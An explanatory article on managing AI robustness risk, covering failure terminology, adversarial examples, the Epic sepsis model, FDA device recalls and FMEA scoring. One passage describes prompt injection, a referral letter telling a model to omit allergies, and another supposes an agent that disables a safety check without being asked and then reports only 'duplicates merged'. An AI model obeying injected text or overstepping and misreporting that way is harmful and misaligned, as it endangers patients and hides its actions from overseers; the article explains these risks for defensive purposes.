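# Robustness risk management for AI systems: malfunctions, failure modes and the criticality of intended use

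## What does it mean to manage the robustness risk of an AI system?

Robustness risk management is the practice of finding out how an AI system can go wrong in use, how that would affect people, and how much protection the use therefore needs. It also covers what takes over when the system stops, or when it keeps running but can no longer be trusted. The answers depend on the use at least as much as on the technology. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), an assessment catalogue from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, illustrates this with handwriting recognition software, which can suggest how to complete a half-written word or verify signatures on contracts. Suppose it errs once in a hundred inputs in both uses. Someone writing a note can ignore a wrong suggestion, but a bank that checks a thousand contracts a month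 gets ten wrong results, some of which let a forgery through while others turn away an honest customer. The consequences differ because the *intended use* differs, meaning the task, users, setting and conditions for which a provider supplies the system (EU law calls this the "intended purpose").

### Faults, failures and harm

Engineers had terms for such problems well before machine learning became common. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines three linked terms. A *failure* is the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the known or supposed cause of an error. Faults can lie dormant for years, and many errors never reach the user.

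In the signature checker, for example, someone might label a batch of forged signatures as genuine, and training on that batch would leave the model with badly set parameters. Those parameters are the fault, which stays dormant until someone submits a signature in that style. The model then computes too high a similarity score, which is the error. If a second check catches the score, the error goes no further. If the program displays "genuine", it has failed. A component's failure is a fault in the system that contains it, so the bank's contract system now has a fault, a forged contract held as valid.

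Other engineers use these words differently. In the reliability tradition of Rausand, which *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) summarises, a fault is the state in which an item can no longer do its job, so it commonly comes after the failure. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, follows a software standard in which the error, which can be a human mistake, comes first and the fault is the resulting defect in the software. She warns that the terms have no consistent meaning across standards. Two investigators of the same incident can therefore both write "fault" when one means a defect that led to the failure and the other means the state that followed it. From here on, the three words have the meanings that Avižienis and colleagues gave them.

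*Malfunction*, a wider and more practical term, means any departure from what the system should do in its intended use, including a wrong output from software that runs exactly as programmed. A *failure mode* is one specific way of malfunctioning. A *partial failure* leaves the system running but degraded, or wrong only for some inputs, people or functions. For example, a signature checker that works for everyone except people who sign in Arabic script has partially failed, possibly since its first day and without triggering an alarm.

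A malfunction does not always cause harm, but it can create a *hazard*, a system state that can lead to harm under some conditions. *Safety*, a chapter of a Carnegie Mellon University textbook on machine learning, gives the example of a delivery robot that drives too fast along a pavement while failing to recognise pedestrians. This harms no one if the pavement is empty. *Harm* is the injury, loss or violated right, and *severity* is how bad the harm is. ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide to the safety vocabulary of international standards, defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, according to *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a paper on Chinese safety terminology.

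Avižienis and colleagues define the two ends of a severity scale by comparing a failure's harm with the benefit of correct service. In a minor failure the two are about equal, while in a catastrophic failure the harm is orders of magnitude greater, or too great to compare. A poor word suggestion is close to a minor failure, because it wastes a glance and a good suggestion saves only a few keystrokes. If an automatic checker misses a forged signature on the sale of a house, the loss can cost more than years of automatic checking save. Safeguards reduce such risks but seldom remove them. Poretschkin and colleagues have assessors grade the remaining risk, called the *residual risk*, as negligible, acceptable though not negligible, or unacceptable, and someone has to make that judgement and be accountable for it.

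### Working as built and working as intended

In conventional software, a programmer writes the rules, and a reviewer can compare them with a specification. A learned model is instead produced by a training procedure that adjusts its parameters until its outputs fit a set of examples, so the examples effectively serve as the specification. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) points out that this specification is always incomplete, because no one can collect an example of every possible input. Between the examples, safety depends on an assumption of smoothness, roughly that an input between two known cases should produce an output between theirs. That assumption is hard to guarantee for some learning methods.

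The report traces the errors of image recognition to four causes that involve no defect in the code. The training pictures may leave out some conditions of use. Training favours common cases at the expense of rare ones. The model may learn a cue that happens to accompany the right answer, as when a system for telling bears from dogs turned out to rely on snow in the background. Finally, people make mistakes when labelling the pictures. Poretschkin and colleagues describe a case similar to the bear example, in which a ship classifier relied mainly on the waves. Its developers discovered this with a heat map, which marks the parts of an image that most influence the output, and retrained the model on pictures with more varied wave patterns.

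A system can thus work as built and still not work as intended. Engineers check the first through *verification* (did we build the system correctly?) and the second through *validation* (did we build the right system?). Avižienis and colleagues define failure by the intended function, so a service that complies with its written specification can still fail, because the specification may describe that function badly. They accept that this makes failure partly a matter of judgement, and that people may recognise a failure only after its consequences appear.

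Car makers have divided the problem between two standards. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic parts. ISO 21448 covers hazards from "functional insufficiencies", where the parts work but the function is still not good enough. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses this division to sort sensor problems. A light detector that loses sensitivity or firmware that crashes falls mainly under the first standard, misleading radar reflections fall under the second, and a cracked lens that lets moisture condense falls under both. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that companies must do extra work to keep the two sets of analyses consistent. The division makes no difference to a pedestrian the car fails to detect, but it does affect the remedy, since a new lens will not fill a gap in the training data.

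A single safety analysis can cover both hardware failures and poor model performance. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) presents a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to its possible causes, for an emergency braking system. The tree assumes that the camera works perfectly, and its basic causes of a malfunctioning alert include both random hardware failures and insufficient performance of the learned classifier.

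A system can do harm even when it works as intended, and Khlaaf thinks AI developers forget this too readily. Even a complete list of malfunctions therefore does not include every hazard. For example, an automated car that moves into the correct lane before a turn has met its requirement, but it may have forced another driver to brake hard. Khlaaf's safety requirement for the same manoeuvre forbids the car to cross a lane boundary if that would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, accelerate, brake or corner at more than two metres per second squared.

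### Robustness, accuracy, security and functional safety

People who discuss AI safety often let these four run together. *Accuracy* on ordinary inputs is the share of right answers on the kind of material the system normally receives. *Robustness* is the ability to keep performing acceptably under disturbances that one can expect in the intended use, such as rain on the lens, a tilted sign or a noisy microphone. For a model f, the textbook chapter *Safety* gives the usual formal version:

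for all x and x′, if d(x, x′) < ε, then f(x) = f(x′).

Here d measures how far apart two inputs are and ε sets the size of the neighbourhood. A small enough change to the input must leave the output unchanged. The formula does not require the output to be correct, so a model that answers "stop sign" to every picture satisfies it perfectly but is useless. A model can also recognise clear, upright signs but fail to recognise them after a slight rotation. Any model that tells two things apart has inputs close to the dividing line, where a tiny change flips the answer, so no useful model is robust everywhere. Choosing d is the hard part for the engineer, because a measure that captures blur will not capture rotation. A claim of robustness is therefore not very informative unless it names the disturbance.

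Khlaaf distinguishes *safety*, which keeps a system from harming its surroundings, from *security*, which keeps hostile surroundings from harming the system. Robustness overlaps with security in the *adversarial example*, an input with a slight alteration that causes a large mistake. For example, researchers made a model classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign by putting a few small stickers on it. Poretschkin and colleagues treat such inputs under robustness, arguing that they generally reveal weaknesses that matter even without an attacker. This approach is sensible for finding weaknesses, but it can mislead anyone estimating risk. A pattern of dirt that fools the model may appear on one in a million signs, but an attacker who knows the pattern can put it on any sign, so its frequency in ordinary driving can't be used to estimate the risk of an attack.

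*Functional safety* concerns what a malfunction does to the outside world. The textbook chapter borrows an illustration from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, a pressure tank full of flammable gas. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, but if it does, the pressure is higher and the explosion worse. A relief valve makes even a thinner tank safe. In an AI system, greater accuracy and robustness correspond to the thicker walls, and the valve corresponds to measures outside the model, in what Poretschkin and colleagues call the *embedding*, the software and equipment around it. In their example, a device's camera does not recognise glass as an obstacle, but pressure sensors prevent damage by stopping the device when it meets resistance, without improving the recognition. Functional safety does not cover cases where nothing has malfunctioned, such as when a person runs into the road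 and a car detects her correctly but cannot brake in time.

The meaning of "robustness" also varies. The OECD's *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, part of an intergovernmental set of AI principles, uses it to mean withstanding or overcoming adverse conditions in general, including digital attacks. That breadth is harmless in a policy statement but hides too much in an analysis. The textbook chapter reports intense interest in model robustness as a safety strategy across industry, government and universities, often to the exclusion of everything else. This is the chapter's own observation, not a survey finding, but a team with good robustness figures could easily believe it has dealt with safety when it has only made one cause of harm rarer.

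### Where correct processing should end

Poretschkin and colleagues use two concepts to describe how much disturbance a system must withstand. The *application domain* is the range of inputs that the system should process correctly in operation. The *application boundary* is the level of disturbance beyond which the system is no longer expected to process an input correctly, and where something should intercept the input. In their image-recognition example, pedestrian detection, the boundary is a degree of occlusion, meaning how much of the person an object hides.

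Suppose a developer sets the boundary at half the body hidden. A woman whose legs are hidden behind a parked car falls within it, so the developer must show by testing that the detector finds her. The developer can demand a higher detection rate for people who are almost fully visible than for people near the limit. A man with only a hand showing above a van falls outside the boundary. The robustness requirement does not cover him, but he is still in danger, so interception has to take over. That can be difficult, because little or nothing in the picture reveals the person behind the van, and the car may have to slow down for the van itself. The National Academies similarly recommend that when a vision system cannot identify an object a hundred metres ahead, it should reduce speed, move closer and look again.

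A system can also intercept faulty outputs. If the software estimates that a pedestrian is moving at 35 kilometres an hour, a simple check can reject the figure and call on a second unit. But a check that relies on machine learning will make its own mistakes. The National Academies make this point about detectors that should recognise when a car has left its *operational design domain*, the conditions in which it is permitted to drive (say, motorways by day in good weather).

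The developer decides where to set the boundary, which makes it easy to cheat. A developer who sets it at one tenth instead of one half will easily pass the robustness tests, but just as many pedestrians will stand behind vans, and protecting them will depend entirely on the interception.

### From intended use to emergency plan

The concepts fit together in a fixed order of work. For the signature checker at the bank it runs like this:

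1. The supplier and the bank write down the intended use: which documents, whose signatures, what quality of scan, and whether a clerk looks at the result.
2. They list the failure modes. The checker may accept a forgery, reject a genuine signature, return nothing, or take so long that staff stop using it.
3. They follow each failure mode to its consequences for particular people, such as an owner who loses a house or an applicant whose loan arrives too late.
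4. From the consequences they grade the *criticality* of the use, which is a measure of how bad a malfunction can be there.
5. The grade sets the *protection requirement*, the level of safeguards and of evidence that the use demands.
6. They arrange a *fallback*, here a clerk with a file of reference signatures.
7. They write an emergency plan for the day when the bank learns that the checker has been accepting forgeries for three weeks. Someone must have the authority to switch it off, and others must trace the contracts and tell the parties.
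8. After any incident they revise the earlier steps, including the intended use if it proves to have been wrong.

Parts of this order are standard practice. The textbook chapter has four steps, from identifying hazards to giving evidence that the mitigations work. The National Academies list eight steps for a functional safety assessment, from hazard analysis through design and testing to maintenance and certification. Neither list has a separate step for an emergency that the safeguards did not prevent. The intended use comes first because a team needs it to judge the model's test score. A score of 98 percent is excellent for word suggestions but may be unacceptable for signatures on contracts.

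No single party can do all of this. The *developer* builds the system, and the *provider*, often the same company, supplies it under its own name. They know the training data, the tests and the application boundary. The *deployer*, here the bank, puts the system to use and knows what the developer usually cannot: which decisions depend on the output, who is harmed by a wrong one, and whether a clerk has time to check. The *operator* runs the system day to day and will probably be the first to notice a problem, if anyone does. *Regulators* set duties that grow with the criticality of the use, and they receive reports of the most serious incidents. An *emergency service* is involved only in some failures, such as when a driverless car stops across a junction or a hospital loses a system it depends on. Its crews then need to know how to make the system safe. Under the OECD principle, people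 should have mechanisms to override, repair or decommission a system that threatens undue harm. These mechanisms are of little use unless the parties have agreed beforehand who may use them and the developer has told the deployer which failures to look for.

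## In what ways do AI systems fail, wholly or in part?

A clerk, nurse or driver working with a failing AI system sees the symptoms but seldom the cause. Whether anyone reacts depends on those symptoms, so the table below sorts failure modes by what an operator would notice.

| What the operator sees | Example | Frequent causes |
|---|---|---|
| No output | The signature checker shows an error page | Remote service down, missing input |
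| Late output | A collision warning sounds after the impact | Overloaded server, slow data feed |
| Visibly wrong output | A dictation tool returns gibberish | Corrupted file, broken microphone |
| Plausible but wrong output | A car reads a 30 sign as an 80 | Sensor noise, unfamiliar input, deliberate attack |
| Output wrong only for some people or conditions | The signature checker fails people who sign in Arabic script | Gaps or bias in the training data |
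| Slow decline | A fraud filter catches slightly less each month | Changes in the world, in the data feed or in the model version |

Failures further down the table are harder to notice. One component can fail in several of these ways. If a camera's sensor dies, the picture goes black and the driver notices at once. If the sensor only adds faint noise, the picture looks fine to a person but may still cause the model to make errors.

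### When the output stops or comes late

Many AI products send each input over the internet to a model that another company runs. Suppose a hospital's dictation tool needs the hospital network, an internet connection and the model company's servers, and each works 99.9 percent of the time. If they fail independently, all three are working about 99.7 percent of the time (0.999³ ≈ 0.997), so the tool is unavailable for about 26 hours a year.

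A late answer can be as useless as no answer. A car at 100 kilometres an hour travels 14 metres in half a second, so if a warning about a pedestrian is delayed that long, the car may already have reached the pedestrian.

Outages are easy to recognise unless the software around the model hides them. For example, if a programmer makes the screen show "low risk" whenever the server does not respond, an outage produces a wrong output.

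### Why a wrong answer can look right

A model seldom stops working when its input is damaged or unfamiliar. A simple classifier for 43 kinds of traffic sign will assign one of the 43 to a snow-covered sign, or to a photograph of a cow, because those are its only possible outputs. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) calls such mistakes "reasoning failures" and traces them to sensor noise, changes in lighting and differences between the training data and the data in operation. In the paper's simulation, automated vehicles follow a human-driven one and a classifier reads the speed limits. If it misreads a sign, the vehicles get the wrong limit even though every camera and brake works. The simulation does not measure how often this would happen on real roads. Small disturbances can also cause failures,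 as in Poretschkin and colleagues' example of an automated car that fails to detect a pedestrian because of image noise.

Testers cannot find all such inputs to an AI system by trying the extremes. That method suits a simple form that accepts ages from 18 to 65, where they can enter 17, 18, 65 and 66 and be fairly confident about the rest. *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* (2022), a paper from a German institute for occupational safety, points out that it works poorly for AI because the range of possible inputs is so large and complex. Even at 28 by 28 pixels and 256 shades of grey, there are 256⁷⁸⁴ possible pictures, a number with 1,889 digits.

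A model's confidence is not a reliable guide to whether its answer is correct. One measure of confidence is how far an input lies from the boundary between two classes. According to the same paper, a large distance indicates a reliable answer only where there were plenty of training examples. Where examples were scarce, the position of the boundary is itself largely a product of error, so the distance is uninformative and the model may classify the cow as a stop sign with 99 percent confidence.

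An attacker can search for inputs that produce such mistakes, and a simplified model shows why tiny changes are enough. Let the model multiply each pixel by a weight w, add up the results, and answer "pedestrian" if the total is high enough. An attacker who may change each pixel by at most ε shifts every pixel in whichever direction lowers the total, which falls by

ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

With 50,000 pixels, weights of size 0.01 and ε = 0.01, the total falls by 5. Random noise of the same strength raises some terms and lowers others, so most of it cancels and the total typically moves by only about 0.02. Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but they often behave much like one when the input changes very slightly. This is why a model that performs well under ordinary noise can still fail on an adversarial example.

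Attacks on language models can consist of plain text. In *prompt injection*, someone places an instruction in material the model will process, such as a line in a referral letter telling the model to leave out allergies. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Sebin, 2026) reviews the evidence on AI in health care and cites studies in which injected instructions or invented clinical facts substantially altered a model's answers.

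An *agent*, a model that carries out tasks by operating other software, can also fail through its actions. For example, an agent asked to merge a clinic's duplicate patient records might disable a safety check that blocks the merge. Its final message, "duplicates merged", would be accurate, but only a log, if one exists, would show that it had disabled the check without being asked.

### Failures for some people or in some conditions

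An average can hide a partial failure. If a system is right for 95 percent of 900 patients but only 60 percent of another 100, its overall accuracy is still 91.5 percent. Such a failure can result from what the developers chose to predict. Sebin and Sebin describe an algorithm that used health spending as a stand-in for medical need and systematically underestimated how ill Black patients were. Sensors can also cause such failures. Pulse oximeters, which clip onto a finger to measure blood oxygen, missed low oxygen more often in Black patients. They are not AI systems, but their errors carry over to a model that uses their readings as input.

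For a condition such as fog, testers can run the system on the same labelled pictures twice, once clean and once with artificial fog of a set density, and compare the share of correct answers. Repeating this with denser fog shows where performance falls below the required level, and the application boundary should lie before that point. The result holds only for the kind of fog tested, and an average over all pictures can hide failures on a few important ones, such as those of children in dark coats.

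### Slow decline

*Drift* is a change after training that makes a model's learned patterns fit worse. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two forms. In covariate shift, the inputs change, as when a hospital starts to admit older patients. In concept drift, the relation between the inputs and the right answer changes, as when a new disease produces symptoms that used to point to influenza.

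A change in the mix of patients can make a warning system's alarms much less reliable. If 600 of 10,000 patients have a disease, a model that detects 60 percent of them and raises a false alarm for 10 percent of the others produces 360 correct alarms and 940 false ones, so 28 percent of its alarms are correct. If only 200 have the disease, the same model produces 120 correct alarms and 980 false ones, and the share of correct alarms falls to 11 percent. The staff will probably start to ignore the alarms, although the model's ability to tell ill from healthy patients has not changed. Sebin and Sebin cite a model used nationwide at the Veterans Health Administration, the US health service for former soldiers, whose false alarms increased over time while the share of correct alarms fell.

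Some sudden changes go unnoticed. A laboratory that switches its glucose reports from milligrams per decilitre to millimoles per litre divides every figure by about 18. If the software then discards the unusually low values and fills in an average, the model keeps running without any real glucose data. A new model version can also introduce errors that users don't expect, even when it is more accurate overall. An update that corrects 30 errors and introduces 20 new ones raises accuracy from 95 to 96 percent on 1,000 test cases, but users who have learned to watch for the old errors may miss the new ones. Software updates are common. In an analysis that Sebin and Sebin cite, 44.9 percent of the radiology AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved had undergone a software version update.

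### The Epic sepsis model

In a well-known case from American hospitals, an AI system seemed to work but did not work well enough. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes electronic health record software, released a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on the records of 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67 percent, according to a summary by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* adds that only 12 percent of the alerts were correct and that the model flagged 17 percent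 of stays without sepsis. That works out to 843 correct alerts and about 6,100 false ones. The area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than one without, was 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. Epic's own documents gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

The Epic sepsis model was less accurate than claimed, but not because of a bug. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that the company had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The model also used antibiotic prescriptions as an input. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so a score that rises afterwards comes late. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict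 depends on hospital factors* reports worse results in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. The AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 across the outside evaluations listed in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

These figures describe the first version. Epic released the second in November 2022. It is trained on each hospital's own data and uses a clinical definition of sepsis, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 patient encounters in four US health systems. The AUC rose to between 0.82 and 0.92, from 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients.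 The new results are in line with or better than the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, which pooled studies of Epic's prediction models, had found them weaker and more variable in practice than in Epic's own figures.

The new version still fails in part. When the researchers set the alert threshold at each site so that the model would detect 60 percent of sepsis cases, 13 to 26 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. That threshold was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital similar to the Michigan site that copied Emory's setting would miss more cases without any sign of a fault.

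Epic advises against using scores from the first hour of a stay if the patient has no blood count yet, so the study excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. They made up between 10 and 30 percent of all sepsis cases, depending on the site. If they are counted as missed, the detection rate in Michigan falls from 60 to about 42 percent. The study's definition of sepsis also required cultures and antibiotics, so it left out patients whose sepsis both the model and the doctors overlooked.

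By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version. More than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

### Is a silent failure worse than an outage?

A partial failure is often worse than a complete one, because an outage prompts people to use the fallback. When a sepsis alert system crashes, the ward knows that it has to screen patients by other means. A ward with the first Epic model would have gone on receiving alerts, for about 18 in every 100 stays. Nothing on the screen would have indicated that the model was missing two in three sepsis cases, so staff would have had no reason to look harder. It took researchers with ten months of records to establish how many cases it missed. They did not show how many patients were harmed, and doctors recognise many cases without an alert.

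A rough calculation shows what matters most. Let an outage last T₁ days and add an average harm a to every case that people handle without the system. Let a silent failure last T₂ days, affect a share q of cases and do harm b in each of those. With the same number of cases each day, the silent failure does more harm if

q · b · T₂ > a · T₁.

Suppose a fault corrupts 2 percent of outputs for 90 days before anyone notices, while an outage would last one day. The fault then produces 1.8 days' worth of wrong outputs, so the outage is worse only if handling an average case without the system does more than 1.8 times the harm of a wrong output. With a good fallback, it will do much less. The harm from the fault depends as much on the time until someone notices as on the error rate, but developers usually report only the error rate.

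Total failure is worse than partial failure when the fallback is missing or comes too late. If an automated car loses its steering software in a bend, the resulting harm is that of a crash, so a system that misreads about 2 percent of road signs is far preferable. In a hospital, an outage can also affect every patient at once and overwhelm the staff who would take over. Some hospitals already rely on automatic alerts. In their study of the second Epic model, Wong and colleagues could not run both versions silently side by side because the four health systems depended on the alerts for care.

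Silent errors also do less damage when a competent person examines each output. Sebin and Sebin describe a language model that advised clinicians in 16 Kenyan primary-care clinics. Reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 encounters, and 67 of these ended up in the final notes. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in how often treatment failed within 14 days, and the investigators attributed no serious adverse events to the tool. This is reassuring about that use, but a clinician's presence doesn't guarantee safety, because people also follow bad advice.

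### What recalls of medical devices show

Failures of medical devices are unusually well documented because US manufacturers must report certain problems to the FDA, which also publishes recalls (corrections or withdrawals of a product). In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched the 950 AI devices on the FDA's list with its recall database in November 2024 and found 182 recalls involving 60 devices. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 recalls. Delayed or lost function accounted for only 44, but those recalls covered about 756,000 units. Forty-three percent of the recalls came within a year of the device's clearance, about twice the rate for all devices that reached the market by the same route.

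*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counted 113 recalls of 40 devices and attributed three quarters of the recalls to software. Its examples include wrong doses of medication, delays in starting equipment, and scans that were lost or went to several patients' files. Many of these are ordinary software faults, which a team can easily overlook if it focuses too much on its model.

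*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports recalls for 43 of 903 devices. The most commonly reported problems concerned how people used the device (12 devices), software operation (11) and output (10). Manufacturers had recalled 2.6 percent of devices with a clinical performance study and 7.8 percent of those without one. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation. Neither study proves that better testing would have prevented the recalls, since the two groups of devices differ in other ways. In Ren and colleagues' statistical model, missing information about clinical studies was associated with a recall rate 1.39 times as high, but the plausible range, 0.84 to 3.52, includes no difference.

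Recall figures also overrepresent visible failures. A manufacturer can recall a device only after someone notices a problem, so a scanner that will not start is more likely to appear in the figures than one that misses one tumour in fifty.

### Why incident databases give no failure rates

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of uses, and incident databases contain at best the first number. One example is the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. A Reuters investigation, republished in Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), found that the FDA had received eight reports of malfunctions or injury in the roughly three years before the manufacturer added AI, and at least 100 in the four years or so afterwards, about nine times as many a year. The FDA's reports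 do not include the number of operations, so the increase could reflect greater use of the system rather than more reports per operation. The current owner says that the reports show only that the system was in use when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence links it to the injuries. The FDA cautions that reports often lack detail, sometimes repeat the same incident and cannot establish blame on their own.

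Babic and colleagues examined 943 reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023 in MAUDE, the FDA's main database for adverse events involving medical devices. Fewer than five devices accounted for over 98 percent of the reports. These may be the worst devices, the most widely used, or the ones whose manufacturers report most conscientiously. None of the reports included where the event took place, and 73 percent did not indicate whether a health professional had reported it. Two were filed as deaths, though according to the reports, neither death was related to the device.

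MAUDE's categories are a further obstacle. The database sorts events into malfunctions, injuries and deaths, which suits a single event such as a pump stopping. Drift or a higher error rate in one group of patients is a pattern across many cases, and a doctor who sees one of the errors may take it for ordinary bad luck. Babic and colleagues argue that the FDA's notion of a malfunction does not capture such patterns.

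Incident reports can still reveal failure modes that nobody had thought of, since one credible report is enough to show that a failure can happen. To learn how often it happens, a hospital needs its own records of how many times it used the system. Sebin and Sebin therefore propose tracking harm and near misses per use. This rate includes only errors that somebody recognised, so the hospital also has to check a random sample of outputs that drew no complaint.

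## How are the consequences of a malfunction worked out?

A list of failure modes is useful only once someone has traced each one to the people it would affect. The textbook chapter *Safety* describes two ways to do this, which teams can combine. In a forward analysis, the team starts from a possible mistake in a component and works out what hazards could follow. In a backward analysis, the team starts from a hazard, perhaps one known from an accident, and looks for everything that could cause it. No technique guarantees that analysts will find every hazard, so the result depends heavily on what they know about the system and its use.

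A hypothetical hospital alert system can illustrate the main methods. The software reads each patient's vital signs and laboratory results every 15 minutes. It sends a message to the nurse's phone if a patient seems likely to need intensive care within 12 hours.

### Forward from a component: FMEA

The aerospace and car industries have long used *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), and hospitals have used it since the early 1990s, according to Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*. A team of people with different jobs, here perhaps a nurse, a doctor, a laboratory manager and a programmer, works through these steps:

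1. They list the functions of the system, or the steps of a process.
2. For each function they list the failure modes. It helps to ask whether the function could stop, work only in part, do too much or do something unintended.
3. They write down the effect of each failure mode and score its severity from 1 to 10.
4. They write down the cause and score how often it is likely to occur, again from 1 to 10.
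5. They note the existing checks and score how hard it is to detect the failure in time, with 10 for the hardest.
6. They multiply the three scores to get the *risk priority number* (RPN).
7. They decide on remedies, starting with the highest numbers, and then score the failure modes again.

Engineers who rank failure modes by how critical they are often call the method FMECA, in which the C stands for criticality. For the hospital alert, part of the table might look like this:

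| Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Difficulty of detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alert for a deteriorating patient | Laboratory changes its units | Treatment starts hours late | 9 | 3 | 8 | 216 |
| Flood of false alarms | Threshold too low for the ward | Nurses lose time | 4 | 8 | 3 | 96 |
| Visible outage | Server failure | Nurses check patients by hand | 6 | 4 | 1 | 24 |

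Suppose the laboratory used to report lactate, which rises when tissues lack oxygen, in milligrams per decilitre and switches to millimoles per litre. Every figure becomes about nine times smaller. A worrying 36 is now reported as 4, which the model treats as low, so it sends no alert. The team gives this malfunction a 9 for severity because a patient could die and a 3 for occurrence because laboratories rarely change units. It gets an 8 for detection because a missing alert looks the same as a stable patient, whereas an outage gets a 1 because the nurses see it immediately.

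The team would therefore deal with the change of units first. A daily comparison of the ward's average lactate with last month's might lower the detection score to 2 and the RPN to 9 × 3 × 2 = 54. Severity stays at 9, because the check does not reduce the harm to an overlooked patient. False alarms would then top the list.

The scores also depend on how far the team traces each effect. The team gave false alarms a 4 for severity because each one takes a nurse a few minutes. But nurses who receive dozens a day may stop responding, and then a patient can die because a correct alert was ignored. If the team counts that consequence, severity rises to 9 and the RPN to 9 × 8 × 3 = 216, the same as for the change of units.

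### The trouble with multiplying ranks

Suppose an alert can go to the wrong ward while a patient is bleeding to death, and the team scores this fault 10 × 2 × 3. Another fault sends every message twice, and the team scores it 3 × 4 × 5. Both have a risk priority number (RPN) of 60, though only the misdirected alert can kill. Shebl and colleagues point out that 24 different combinations of scores give 60.

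The scores are *ordinal*, meaning that they rank cases but do not fix the distances between them. Mississippi State University's *PFMEA Severity Occurence Detection Criteria*, for example, assigns a severity of 1 to a failure that the customer will probably not notice, 4 to 6 to one that causes some dissatisfaction, and 7 to 8 to one that causes a high degree of it. Multiplying these scores treats an 8 as twice as bad as a 4, which the descriptions do not support.

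Occurrence scores can distort the risk priority number (RPN) even when they correspond to actual frequencies. In the hospital analyses that Shebl and colleagues examined, a score of 5 meant one event in six months, 8 meant about one a month, and 9 meant one every three or four days. Raising the score from 5 to 8 increases the RPN by 60 percent for an event that is six times as frequent, while raising it from 8 to 9 adds only 12.5 percent for an event that is more than eight times as frequent.

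The products also form an uneven scale. Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur, and the next largest after 1,000 is 900. The combinations 3 × 8 × 8 and 8 × 3 × 8 both give 192, but raising severity, the first factor, by one point increases the first product to 256 and the second only to 216.

Hospitals disagree on what counts as a high RPN. *Use of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Methods*, a review of work in children's hospitals, lists studies that set the limit at 65, 150 and 212.5. The false alarms in the example, with an RPN of 96, would be a high risk under the lowest limit but not the other two. The study that set the limit at 65 scored severity only from 1 to 5, so its RPNs are not comparable with the rest.

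Analysts still multiply scores. *Data-driven FMEA approach for hazard identification and risk evaluation in digital health*, for example, multiplies three scores, each from 1 to 10. A crude ranking may be good enough for deciding what to discuss first, and according to the textbook chapter, rough categories such as "likely" and "severe" are sufficient for that. It is dangerous, however, to used a fixed limit to drop every failure mode that scores below it, because some of those can kill.

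### The Action Priority tables

The car industry's own manuals have moved away from the RPN. The Automotive Industry Action Group, an American trade body, suggested in its 2008 manual that companies should not use the RPN as their main measure of risk (AIAG, 2008). In 2019 it published a joint handbook with its German counterpart, the VDA, that replaces the RPN with a grade called the *Action Priority*, according to the VDA's quality centre (VDA QMC, 2023).

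The team still scores severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10, then looks up the combination in a table that assigns each of the 1,000 possibilities a high, medium or low priority. Severity has the most weight, followed by occurrence and then detection, according to slides by AIAG and VDA (2019). Bioprocess Online's *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number* reports that the team must find a suitable remedy or improve the existing controls if the priority is high, and should do so if it is medium. The priority grades the need for action rather than the risk itself. A correction sheet, AIAG (2020), adds that the priority stays the same if the team takes no action. The engineering body SAE International added the method to its own FMEA standard, *J1739* (2021).

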